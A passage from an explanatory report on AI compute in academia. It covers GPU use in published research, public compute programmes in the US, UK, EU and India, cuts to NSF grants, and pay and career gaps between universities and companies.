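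Fifty people who answered a call on Twitter and academic message boards are a weak sample, but much larger studies of published papers give the same number. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very many. Papers tend to understate their GPU use. When Hao and colleagues asked first authors, 46% said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated and 15% said they had used fewer.

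The speed of researchers' chips has grown more than the number of chips they use. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Among the papers that gave usable details, the median peak speed rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to that of four A100 GPUs. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more, and those include papers by company researchers.

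Four GPUs are enough to pretrain a small model. Khandelwal and colleagues tested nearly 3,000 combinations of hardware and settings on well-known models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They timed a few steps of each run and extrapolated to the full length. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights that its developers had trained on 64 GPUs for three days, would take 18 days on four A100 GPUs. The model with 2.8 billion weights would take 71 days, and the one with 6.9 billion would take 170. The last two runs are possible but leave little room for mistakes, because a doctoral student who finds an error in month five of the longest one has to start again.

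The title *$100K or 100 Days* refers to two ways a researcher can train Pythia-1B: in about eight days on four H100s, which cost $130,000, or in 108 days on two gaming cards, which cost $4,000. Only 17% of survey respondents reported pretraining models with fewer than a billion weights, while 70–80% used GPUs for fine-tuning, training small models and running existing ones.

### Which questions fit the equipment

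The table sorts research questions by the compute they need. Its verdicts are based on a four-GPU group with A100s and a large cluster similar to Harvard's.

| Kind of research | What it needs | Group with four GPUs | Cluster of 1,100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and small models | Nothing, or a few GPUs for days | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | A few GPUs for hours or days, more for large models | Yes, for small and medium open-weight models | Yes, including the largest open-weight models |
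| Study of internals | Enough memory to hold the model and record its activity | Yes, up to tens of billions of weights | Yes, for almost any open-weight model |
| Running agents at scale | Thousands of long runs | Small samples | Yes, with open-weight models |
| Pretraining at scale | Thousands of GPUs for weeks or months | No | Up to about 10<sup>24</sup> operations |

Researchers can do theoretical work without a computing cluster. For example, the argument that a network with billions of weights rarely gets stuck in a local minimum with high loss takes a page of algebra, and a researcher can check it on networks that train in minutes.

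Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It costs little because someone else has already paid for pretraining. In the sample collected by Hao and colleagues, 36% of papers dealt with training after pretraining (such as fine-tuning), 49% with running finished models, and 13% with pretraining. Only the pretraining papers used significantly more GPUs.

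For studying a model's internals, memory matters more than speed. Each weight stored as a 16-bit number takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes and fits on one gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes, or two 80-gigabyte A100s. A model with a trillion weights takes 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 A100s and leave no room to record the model's activity. Researchers can halve or quarter these figures by storing the weights less precisely, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Many universities also have poor connections between machines. In the 2024 survey, 41% of respondents could not run a job across more than one machine, and one respondent complained that this ruled out models with more than 7 billion weights.

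An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools as it goes. Experiments with agents are expensive because outcomes vary, so each task must be attempted several times. Comparing five models on 200 tasks, with ten attempts each, takes 10,000 runs. If a run costs $1, the experiment costs $10,000, which a grant can pay for. If each run takes many hours and costs $50, the experiment costs $500,000. The runs are independent of each other, which helps universities, because a group using an open-weight model can spread them over unconnected machines and many weeks, though it must pay the company's price to use a closed model.

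Universities lack computing power for pretraining, and the shortfall is larger than the time for a single run suggests. To find out whether a change in the data or the design made a model better, a researcher has to train versions with and without it, preferably several times each. Training five versions three times each takes 15 runs, which would occupy four A100s for nine months even for a model as small as Pythia-1B.

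Without such experiments, the field can believe a wrong explanation for years. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Researchers credited its success largely to the contrastive loss, a training rule that rewards the model for telling the right caption from wrong ones. In 2023, other researchers ran more careful comparisons and found that the rule deserved less credit. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that academic groups are ideal for running such comparisons but mostly can't afford to.

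A cluster like Harvard's makes many of these experiments possible. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take the whole cluster about a month. Sabatini hopes the larger capacity will let researchers use many GPUs at once for months at a time, which he says Harvard has never been able to do. But the cluster is still too small to study abilities that appear only at the scale of the newest models. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

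### How the gap opened

In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, two of the three researchers behind the later *Science* study, asked who had gained and lost when neural networks took over AI. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI. They treated the Toronto group's ImageNet victory in 2012 as a natural experiment, because hardly anyone had expected it and it suddenly made GPUs important. For each AI conference, they built a comparison by weighting conferences in other areas of computer science so that the combination matched the AI conference's record before 2012. They used the difference between the two after 2012 to estimate what deep learning (the use of large, many-layered neural networks) had changed.

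Each AI conference published an estimated 44 more papers a year involving large technology companies than it would have otherwise, and 40 more involving universities ranked in the world's top 50. Universities ranked from 201 to 300 published an estimated 14 fewer, and those ranked from 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. The loss of 14 is severe, since universities in that band averaged about 20 papers per conference a year across the whole sample.

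There is fairly strong evidence that deep learning favoured rich institutions, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason, because those institutions also had the large datasets and trained people that deep learning required. Ahmed and Wahed attributed part of the divergence to compute based on the words used in the papers, which is indirect evidence. Their data also end in 2019, before large open-weight language models let a group with four GPUs study or fine-tune a model it could not have trained.

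*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) looked at models instead of papers, using a database of about 650 notable ones. It counted a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time, and excluded models that qualified as notable only through wide use, since that criterion favours companies. Academic groups alone built about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies alone built 81% of them in 2022.

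In Besiroglu and colleagues' data, the largest language or image model led by academics was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. It was trained on a national laboratory's supercomputers, yet used less than 1% of the compute of the largest company model. The researchers also compared hardware in papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's largest. Teams with company authors had machines about five times as powerful as other teams', and about 30% of company teams had better machines than any academic team.

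Besiroglu and colleagues thought the cause was partly a lack of money and partly a lack of staff. Large clusters need engineers who can split a model across hundreds of chips and repair failed runs, and universities seldom employ them. Academics had responded by studying models that companies released. The number of NeurIPS papers about BERT, a language model that Google made public in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Besiroglu and colleagues worried that companies would therefore choose which models outsiders could examine. Academics still depend on released models. Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, was the most used in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied.

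### Whether compute is the main constraint

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, surveyed researchers in the United States about compute, data and talent for *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), and 410 people answered all the questions while 123 answered some. About two-thirds worked in universities and most of the rest in companies.

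In a survey of academic and company researchers, 90% rated specialised knowledge or skill as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire people, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project because of compute. Academics reported spending less money on compute than company researchers but using about as many GPU-hours.

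Several things reduce the apparent conflict between these results and the other studies. CSET collected its survey responses between spring and July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the eight conferences Hao and colleagues studied, papers on large general-purpose models rose from 2% of accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024. The survey also counted an hour on an old GPU the same as an hour on a new one. Gelles and colleagues drew their academics from people who had published in leading venues between 2016 and 2021, so the list was less likely to include anyone whom the rise of deep learning had already pushed out of those venues, as Ahmed and Wahed describe. Fewer than 2% of the people on the list replied.

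The most important reason is that researchers adapt their questions to their equipment. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things" and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of them. Someone who does this will truthfully report that compute rarely gets in the way. Their papers will add to the count of university publications, but none of their models will be among the largest. Academics who already used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough, as one would expect if the shortage affects people who try to work at a larger scale.

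Compute therefore limits which questions academics can ask, and people and data limit how well they answer the rest. Findings on influence fit this. Chen and colleagues ranked papers from each year between 2020 and 2023 by the peak speed of their hardware. The top fifth had 84–90% of the total speed but received only 27–32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and conference, a tenfold increase in speed was associated with a rise of about 3.5 places in a ranking from 0 to 100. A researcher with four GPUs can evidently write an influential paper. But citation counts leave out the experiments that nobody ran, and they measure attention from a field in which most people have similar equipment.

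Gelles and colleagues concluded that giving out compute without also paying for people might widen the gaps it was meant to close, because heavy users are best placed to take it up. Usage in the United States gives this some support. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the country's most research-intensive category, made up about 71% of academic users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

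## Public money and public computers for AI research

Researchers who need more computing power than their university can offer can apply for time on shared supercomputers that governments pay for. Academics who win time usually get it free. They count it in GPU-hours, each of which is one GPU used for one hour. Before researchers get any time, a legislature has to approve the money, an agency has to find a machine and someone to run it, and officials or reviewers have to choose among the applicants. The United States and Britain have both done this for AI since 2024, and their systems have different weak points.

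### The American pilot

In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Congress did not fund the plan, so the National Science Foundation (NSF) began a much smaller pilot in January 2024, using computers that federal agencies already supported and donations from companies. Nvidia offered about $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. Applicants write a short proposal and name the resource they want, so one project may get time on a university supercomputer while another gets API access to a commercial model.

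*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF counts over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. These totals are a poor measure of how much computing each team got, because a team with a few thousand dollars of credits counts the same as one with weeks on a supercomputer.

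The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Its staff will build a single website for applications, train users, answer their questions and coordinate the organisations that lend computers. They will also connect the computers to scientific datasets and take over the parts of the pilot worth keeping.

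The $35 million award doesn't buy chips. Even if all of it did, it would pay for about 1,100 H100s at the price that Khandelwal and colleagues gave for a machine with four, which is roughly the size of Harvard's cluster, and leave nothing for electricity or staff. Spread over five years, the award comes to $7 million a year, less than 2% of the annual sum that the task force proposed. The centre can make NAIRR easier to use, but the amount of computing still depends on NSF's separate spending on supercomputers, including a large new one in Texas, and on what other agencies and companies lend. Money for support staff is still useful, since most of the researchers whom Gelles and colleagues surveyed would have spent extra money on people before compute.

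### Fewer grants from the National Science Foundation

Free GPU time does little for a professor who can't pay a student to use it, and in American universities NSF grants often pay students. President Trump has twice asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half. Congress rejected the first request and has not yet decided on the second.

| Fiscal year (October to September) | President's request | Congress | New grants |
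|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–24, average | – | – | 11,380 |
| 2025 | – | $9.06 billion | about 8,650 |
| 2026 | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion | about 6,100 expected |
| 2027 | $3.96 billion | undecided; House bill $7 billion | – |

The budget figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* and, for the last two years, from *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for the social sciences. A temporary funding measure expires on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026). The grant counts come from Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks federal science funding. The Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026) reported the earlier counts and noted that the 2025 total was the lowest since 1985. Wen (2026)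 gave the estimate for 2026 in a summary of a *Nature* article for the Chinese newspaper *China Science Daily*.

The budget fell by 3% between 2025 and 2026, and the number of new grants fell by about 30%. One reason is that the White House is holding back $1 billion for a programme called Grand Research Challenges, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026) reported in September. The programme is meant for fields that include AI, so some of the money may eventually return to AI researchers, but not through the ordinary grants that any professor can apply for.

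The other reason is that NSF has changed how it pays for grants. Suppose it has $100 million a year for five-year grants of $500,000, and pays each in five equal annual instalments. Each year it starts 200 grants, spending $20 million on their first instalments and $80 million on instalments for older grants. If it switches to paying new grants in full at the start, it still owes $80 million that year on the older ones, and the remaining $20 million covers only 40 new grants. It can fund 80 the next year and 200 again in the fifth. NSF's actual arrangements are more complicated, and Wen notes that NSF has also been paying off older grants early, which makes the drop deeper and shorter. Some of the decline should therefore reverse if the budget holds.

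AAU reported that NSF had made 2,179 new grants by early July 2026, compared with the usual 5,865 by that point in the year. In Physics Today's *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (2026), an NSF spokesperson said that the previous autumn's lapse in federal funding had affected the timing. By 19 August the total had reached 5,684. American doctoral programmes make most of their offers in spring, so a professor whose grant arrives in August gets it too late to recruit that year's students.

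The US government has protected AI research more than other fields. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) requests $655 million for AI, about a sixth of the agency's proposed budget excluding $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker. NSF's directorate for social sciences made only 84 new grants in the first ten and a half months of fiscal 2026, about 11% of its average, and AI was one of the few subjects it still funded. But some AI researchers still lost funding. According to Government Executive, the grants that the government cancelled from April 2025 onwards included work on detecting deepfakes. The Daily Climate's *NSF grant funding falls by half as Trump administration slashes science budgets* puts the cancellations at more than 1,600 grants worth about $1.5 billion, mostly for science education and diversity.

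Ganguli's case for academic research on AI also relies on physicists and mathematicians, and the part of NSF that funds them has made unusually few awards. Joel Widder, a science policy consultant, calculates that NSF's main research account was the same size in 2024 and 2026, but that its six traditional research directorates, which include computer science, lost 16% of their combined funding. Widder (2026) finds in *TIP Was Sold as an Addition* that about a third of that money went to a newer directorate for technology and partnerships, which by law gives a large share of its budget to small businesses.

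### New York pays for its own

Empire AI is a computing centre in New York State that does not depend on federal money. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it in January 2024 as a centre that the state's universities would own together. The founding members were Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the state and city university systems, and the Simons Foundation. The state promised $275 million of an initial budget of more than $400 million, and the universities and private donors agreed to provide the rest. The computers are at the University at Buffalo, where land and electricity cost less than in New York City.

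Empire AI differs from NAIRR mainly in that only researchers at member universities may apply. A professor at Columbia therefore competes with a few thousand colleagues instead of the whole country. Members also have a reason to keep paying, since they own what they pay for. A small college outside the consortium gets nothing directly. Other states can copy the model only if their governor wants it and their universities can afford to contribute. NSF's State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs programme now lets universities, state governments, companies and philanthropists pool money in a similar way, and NSF plans to connect the hubs to NAIRR.

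### Britain's machines

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has its own computers. In summer 2023 the government asked the University of Bristol what it could build with an unlimited budget. The limit was the site's five-megawatt power supply, according to the university's *Building Isambard-AI*. The university had a working machine less than two years after it was funded. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each containing a GPU equivalent to an H100. It joined Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge with 1,024 Intel GPUs, and the two made up AIRR's £250 million first stage.

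The science ministry paid the consultancy London Economics £265,224 to evaluate the programme, according to BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*. The government published the baseline evaluation in November 2026. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that 43 universities had run 414 projects and that the evaluators called the speed of construction "remarkable". Capacity met demand during the period they studied, but they warned that it was already coming under strain as the government gave computing time to start-ups through Sovereign AI, its £500 million fund for British AI companies.

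By late 2026 Isambard-AI was more than 90% full, and some applicants had asked for ten times the time available, according to Olson's *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (2026). The managers keep a little capacity free to prevent long queues.

In the TOP500, the standard list of the world's fastest supercomputers, Isambard-AI fell from 11th in November 2025 to 15th a year later, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. These ranks overstate the machines' standing, because most AI companies do not enter their data centres and the list uses a test of high-precision arithmetic, which matters more for simulating the weather than for training a neural network. Colossus 2 has about 270 times Isambard-AI's capacity.

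### From application to GPU

A British academic who has never used a supercomputer starts with the Gateway route. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from the country's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), sets out the rules. An applicant can ask for 10,000 GPU-hours. A staff member quickly reviews the proposal and puts it in one of three tiers. Every two weeks, UKRI and ministry staff allocate the available time, starting with the top tier and favouring newcomers. They draw lots if there isn't enough time for all the good proposals. The process should take about a month.

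For large awards, a team can request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours under UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, and the applicants review each other. Each reviews up to five proposals from a different pool, so that a harsh score can't help the reviewer's own chances. UKRI automatically rejects applicants who don't submit their reviews on time. It then sorts the proposals into tiers and again uses a partial lottery. The total budget is up to 8 million hours, according to the UK government's *AI open access call*, enough for 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest.

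The last column below uses the earlier assumption that a chip achieves 40% of its peak speed.

| Award | GPU-hours | Time limit | GPUs running non-stop | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | about 5 | 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Smallest large award | 50,000 | 6 months | about 11 | 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Largest award | 1.4 million | 12 months | about 160 | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
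| Whole call | 8 million | 12 months | about 900 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

A Gateway award provides the equivalent of the typical academic's four GPUs, but with newer chips and for three uninterrupted months. This is enough for useful work on pretraining. Pythia-1B takes about eight days to train on four H100s, or 768 GPU-hours, so comparing its variants over 15 runs would take about 11,500 GPU-hours. The standard award is just short of that, but UKRI allows a one-off top-up of 50%. The largest award would be enough to train about 20 models that each take 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The whole call would provide about half the compute used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

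A researcher with a good idea can still fail at several points in this process. The leader of an academic project must be at least a lecturer to apply for a large award, and must show previous use of GPUs. The topic must fit the government's priorities. UKRI provides no money for staff. A Gateway project must use its hours within three months of the award and can't postpone the start, so a professor needs a trained student ready before applying. UKRI and the ministry can also pause anyone's access to make room for urgent national work.

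UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* avoids the staffing problem by attaching computing time to an existing award. Its fellows share 6 million GPU-hours over three years, and UKRI can move unused time from one fellow to another. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government also announced direct funding for laboratories.

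### Two other ways to spend the money

The European Union pools money for supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Its largest machine, JUPITER, opened at Jülich in western Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. It cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. The EU paid half, and Germany's federal and state governments paid the rest. Without sharing the cost, perhaps neither side would have bought a machine this large. European and German bodies each allocate a share of the time under their own rules.

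India's government mostly pays for time on private companies' machines instead of building its own. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, companies bid to join an approved list of suppliers and the government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. By late 2025 the suppliers had offered about 38,000 GPUs, which users could rent for less than a dollar an hour. Renting avoids a long construction project and leaves the companies to replace ageing chips. Users still have to pay at least 60% of the bill, which is harder for a university group than for a start-up with investors. The biggest early allocation went to a company, Sarvam AI, which received 4,096 H100s for six months to build a language model for India. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, more than twice the total for Britain's whole open call.

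### What the money buys

Isambard-AI's director estimates that it will cost about a third of a billion pounds to build and run over five or six years. If it stays 90% busy, it will deliver 215 to 258 million GPU-hours in that time, at £1.30 to £1.55 each. The Amazon contract that Khandelwal and colleagues priced in 2024 cost about $1.85 (roughly £1.40) per GPU-hour for the much slower A100. Rental prices change quickly, but Britain seems to have paid a reasonable price. A Gateway award is worth about £14,000 and the largest award about £2 million.

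The value of what users do with these hours is harder to measure. About two-fifths of AIRR's users told London Economics that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Olson cites a May 2026 survey in which 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they could not otherwise have done their work. Users have good reason to praise free access, and neither figure covers applicants who were turned down. UKRI's lottery offers a better test because some applicants with similar scores win and others lose by chance. An evaluator could compare what the two groups published a few years later.

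The ministry also published an estimate that each pound of public spending on AI computing returns six pounds, and a forecast of demand by the consultancy Technopolis. As Salmon reports it, the forecast puts current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The current figure is hard to believe because it would keep about four million H100s busy all year, roughly a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025. Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced computing, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million hours a year, about 0.1% of 33 billion. The 15% may describe the habits of the survey's respondents, many of whom Technopolis reached through the national facilities. If the estimate of returns relied on the demand forecast, it would be unreliable too.

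### Studying AI or using it

A biologist who trains a network to predict protein shapes and a computer scientist who studies why the network works can apply for the same computing hours. Only the second project is relevant to the argument that universities are needed to understand AI. The totals that NSF and Bruch give for NAIRR and the AIRR figures that Salmon reports do not separate these two kinds of project, so they don't show the share of each in either country. The rules and examples give some indication.

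The priorities for Britain's large awards suggest that using AI comes first. They are materials science, fusion energy, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. A proposal to study how language models fail could fit the last of these, which includes new algorithms, but applicants would have to present it as a contribution to some other science. UKRI's earlier *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* explicitly invited basic research on AI safety and new kinds of network. Gateway still accepts proposals for work on making algorithms resist attack or explain their decisions, at up to 10,000 hours.

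The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* gives six examples of work on Isambard-AI. Two test AI systems. One looks for skin-tone bias in apps that detect skin cancer, and the other examines how easily someone can corrupt an AI agent. The remaining four model proteins, train British language models, map pollution and monitor cattle. Universities choose such examples to impress readers, so these show that some people use the machine to test AI, but not what share of its work that is.

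Britain mainly pays for testing through a government body instead. The autumn 2026 budget gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) from techUK, a trade association for technology companies. That is almost half the cost of AIRR's first stage. In the United States, NAIRR's official aims include making AI easier to interpret and more secure, but the centre's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, says it is specifically aligned with the White House's Genesis Mission, which promotes AI for scientific discovery. NSF separately funds a service for examining the internal workings of open-weight models.

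A government that doubles its public computing may add little to the understanding of AI unless it reserves some computing time for that purpose, as it already does for start-ups. Neither country is misusing the money. Vaccines and fusion are good reasons to buy a supercomputer, and more people work on them than on the theory of neural networks.

### For and against public compute

Supporters of public compute argue that it lets people do research that no investor would pay for and publish it openly. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told Olson that charging fees would force out some socially valuable projects. British supporters also cite national independence. In June 2026 the US government briefly prevented foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models, and the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* calls that "the entire case for sovereign AI in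 a single event". The event is a reason for British companies to have somewhere to train models, but such restrictions matter less to a university group that studies open-weight models, since it keeps the copies it has downloaded.

The most common objection is that the machines age quickly. In October 2026 UKRI removed Dawn from its small-awards route and replaced it with Zenith, a new Cambridge machine with AMD chips. The science ministry (DSIT) put the cost of the Cambridge expansion at £36 million in *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). The next large AIRR machine will cost £750 million. According to DSIT's *AIRR Heterogeneous Supercomputer Host Site Selection* (2026), the first part should start in early 2028 and the full service in the financial year 2029–30. If the compute used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be at least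 about a hundred times greater by then.

An ageing machine is bad for researchers who hope to train models near the frontier, though AIRR was too small for that even when it opened. It matters less to researchers comparing training methods on models with a few billion weights, because those experiments take the same number of operations in 2028 as in 2025. Buying in stages helps, as does renting, which is India's approach. The ministry plans to spend more than half of the £750 million on chips specialised for running finished models, which would suit research on agents better than pretraining.

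Getting electricity can delay construction for longer than getting chips. The new machine will need 20 to 30 megawatts, compared with five for Isambard-AI. A House of Lords committee has begun an inquiry into whether Britain can build enough computing infrastructure, and its concerns include power prices and grid connections (Business Quarter, *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity*, 2026).

Universities are also short of the engineers that large clusters need. UKRI's large awards go to teams that already have these engineers, which is a sensible way to avoid wasting computing time but favours the best-equipped universities. Gateway offsets this by favouring beginners. The San Diego centre's $35 million pays for training and advice, though the same staff have to serve users in 50 states.

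The hardest objection to answer concerns who controls the machine. Britain's ministry will control the access policy for its new supercomputer, whichever institution hosts it. A change of ministers can also stop a project. The Labour government shelved a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh in August 2024, saying that its Conservative predecessor had never funded it, and revived it in June 2025.

The US Congress ordered NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5% below its 2024 level. Widder finds that all six traditional research directorates are below that floor. Eos' *NSF cuts hundreds of science program budgets* (2026) links the cuts to a new programme, X-Labs, which the 2026 budget did not fund. *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, notes the removal of the National Science Board, the body of outside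 scientists that set the agency's policies.

Companies can withdraw donated computing credits as easily as governments can change their priorities, so researchers are safer with several funders that answer to different people. A New York professor can now apply for federal computing time through NAIRR, use Empire AI's machine in Buffalo, and keep working if either one ends its support. Few professors in other states have an equivalent to Empire AI.

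## Pay, careers and publishing in universities and companies

Computing time helps universities only if researchers want to work there, and companies recruit many of the best. Pay and equipment affect where researchers choose to work, and how their employer rewards them then affects which questions they study and which results they publish.

### How universities reward research

An American academic spends about six years on a doctorate and another six to eight working towards tenure, according to the political scientist Kevin Munger in *Saving Academics from Themselves*. Doctoral students need papers, preferably at leading conferences, to get a research job, which is often a temporary postdoctoral post. In the Computing Research Association's annual survey of North American departments, 38% of the assistant professors hired in 2025 were recent postdocs (*Faculty Growth & Attrition*).

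A new assistant professor needs grants and students to run most of the experiments. After several years, a committee considers the professor's papers, citations, grants and graduated students, asks outside experts for letters, and either awards tenure or ends the appointment.

These rewards favour certain questions. Grant panels want some assurance that a plan will work, so applicants tend to propose modest extensions of what they have already shown. Doctoral students need results that they can publish within a year or two and that are clearly their own, which rules out most projects that take ten people. Conferences prefer new findings, so repeating another group's experiment earns little credit. Tenure removes some of the pressure. Munger points to datasets on democracy, economic growth and public opinion that academics have maintained for decades, and that almost no company would have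 a reason to maintain.

Academics publish nearly everything that works, because a result doesn't help their careers until colleagues can read it. They publish much less of what fails. They rarely write a paper about a method that does no better than the old one, even though knowing about it could save other groups months of work.

### How companies reward research

A company researcher's pay usually includes a salary, a bonus and shares, and managers judge the work largely by what it does for the company's models or products. Speed matters because a cheaper way to train a model is worth most before competitors find it. These incentives favour questions whose answers could change the next model. A company can also put fifty people on one problem because none of them needs to write a thesis about it.

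Managers can also end a successful line of work. In the year to July 2026, Google reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting protein structures, and almost a quarter of the paper's full-time core authors left the company. The Chinese technology site ifanr (2026) reported this, citing the *Financial Times*. Google's head of AI for science replied that the teams had widened their work without changing direction.

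A company can lose an advantage by publishing a useful result, but it can also hire researchers for less if it lets them publish. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, *Nature*, 2026) cites evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. Managers therefore have a reason to approve papers that help competitors little, though a weaker one when the company can afford higher salaries.

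### Where new PhDs go

The table shows the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, using CRA survey data reported in the 2026 AI Index. The total includes the few who joined government, and the shares are calculated from the counts.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Total | Industry share | Academic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 154 | 49% | 47% |
| 2014 | 85 | 43 | 136 | 63% | 32% |
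| 2018 | 162 | 73 | 238 | 68% | 31% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 362 | 77% | 22% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 388 | 72% | 27% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 442 | 65% | 33% |

The number of graduates rose by 80 between 2022 and 2024, and the number going into academia rose by 66. The number going to industry stayed flat and industry's share fell by 12 percentage points, although Stanford HAI writes in its summary of the chapter that the share stayed flat. The institute thinks the trend challenges the idea of a brain drain.

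The change may not last. CRA's *Doctoral Programs* has newer figures for PhDs from American universities in all of computing, not just AI. Industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. Industry's share of AI PhDs thus fell at the same time as its share across computing, which has since mostly recovered. Departments didn't know where 578 of the 2,093 graduates of 2025 went, so these shares are uncertain too.

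A graduate whose first job is academic may also be a postdoc who moves to a company two years later. The number of new doctoral graduates will probably fall. The departments that CRA follows over time awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025 but enrolled 15% fewer new doctoral students than the year before.

### How large the pay gap is

In the median American computing department in 2025, assistant professors earned about $131,000 for nine months and full professors about $204,000, according to CRA's *Faculty Salaries*. Many also earn summer income from grants or consulting. Postdocs earned about $66,500.

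Most new computer science PhDs would not earn very high salaries by leaving academia. *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* (Ngo, 2026) reports a projected average starting salary of $121,667, down 4.2% in a year. That is well above a postdoc's pay but no more than a new assistant professor's.

The pay gap between companies and universities is largest among top earners. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* links publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. The best-paid 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn about $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Lee (2026) reports the underlying figures in the Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*. Between 2001 and 2021, top industry earnings rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while top academic earnings rose from $301,000 to $392,000, all in 2015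 prices. Over roughly the same period, industry's share of these researchers rose from 48% to 68%.

Sanders and Schneier mention a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. One year of that would pay the nine-month salaries of about 300 full professors. They advise universities to raise the pay of doctoral students and postdocs and limit the growth of star professors' salaries, rather than compete on these terms. This would help the people who are most likely to leave early, but a $10,000 raise won't keep a postdoc who has a million-dollar offer.

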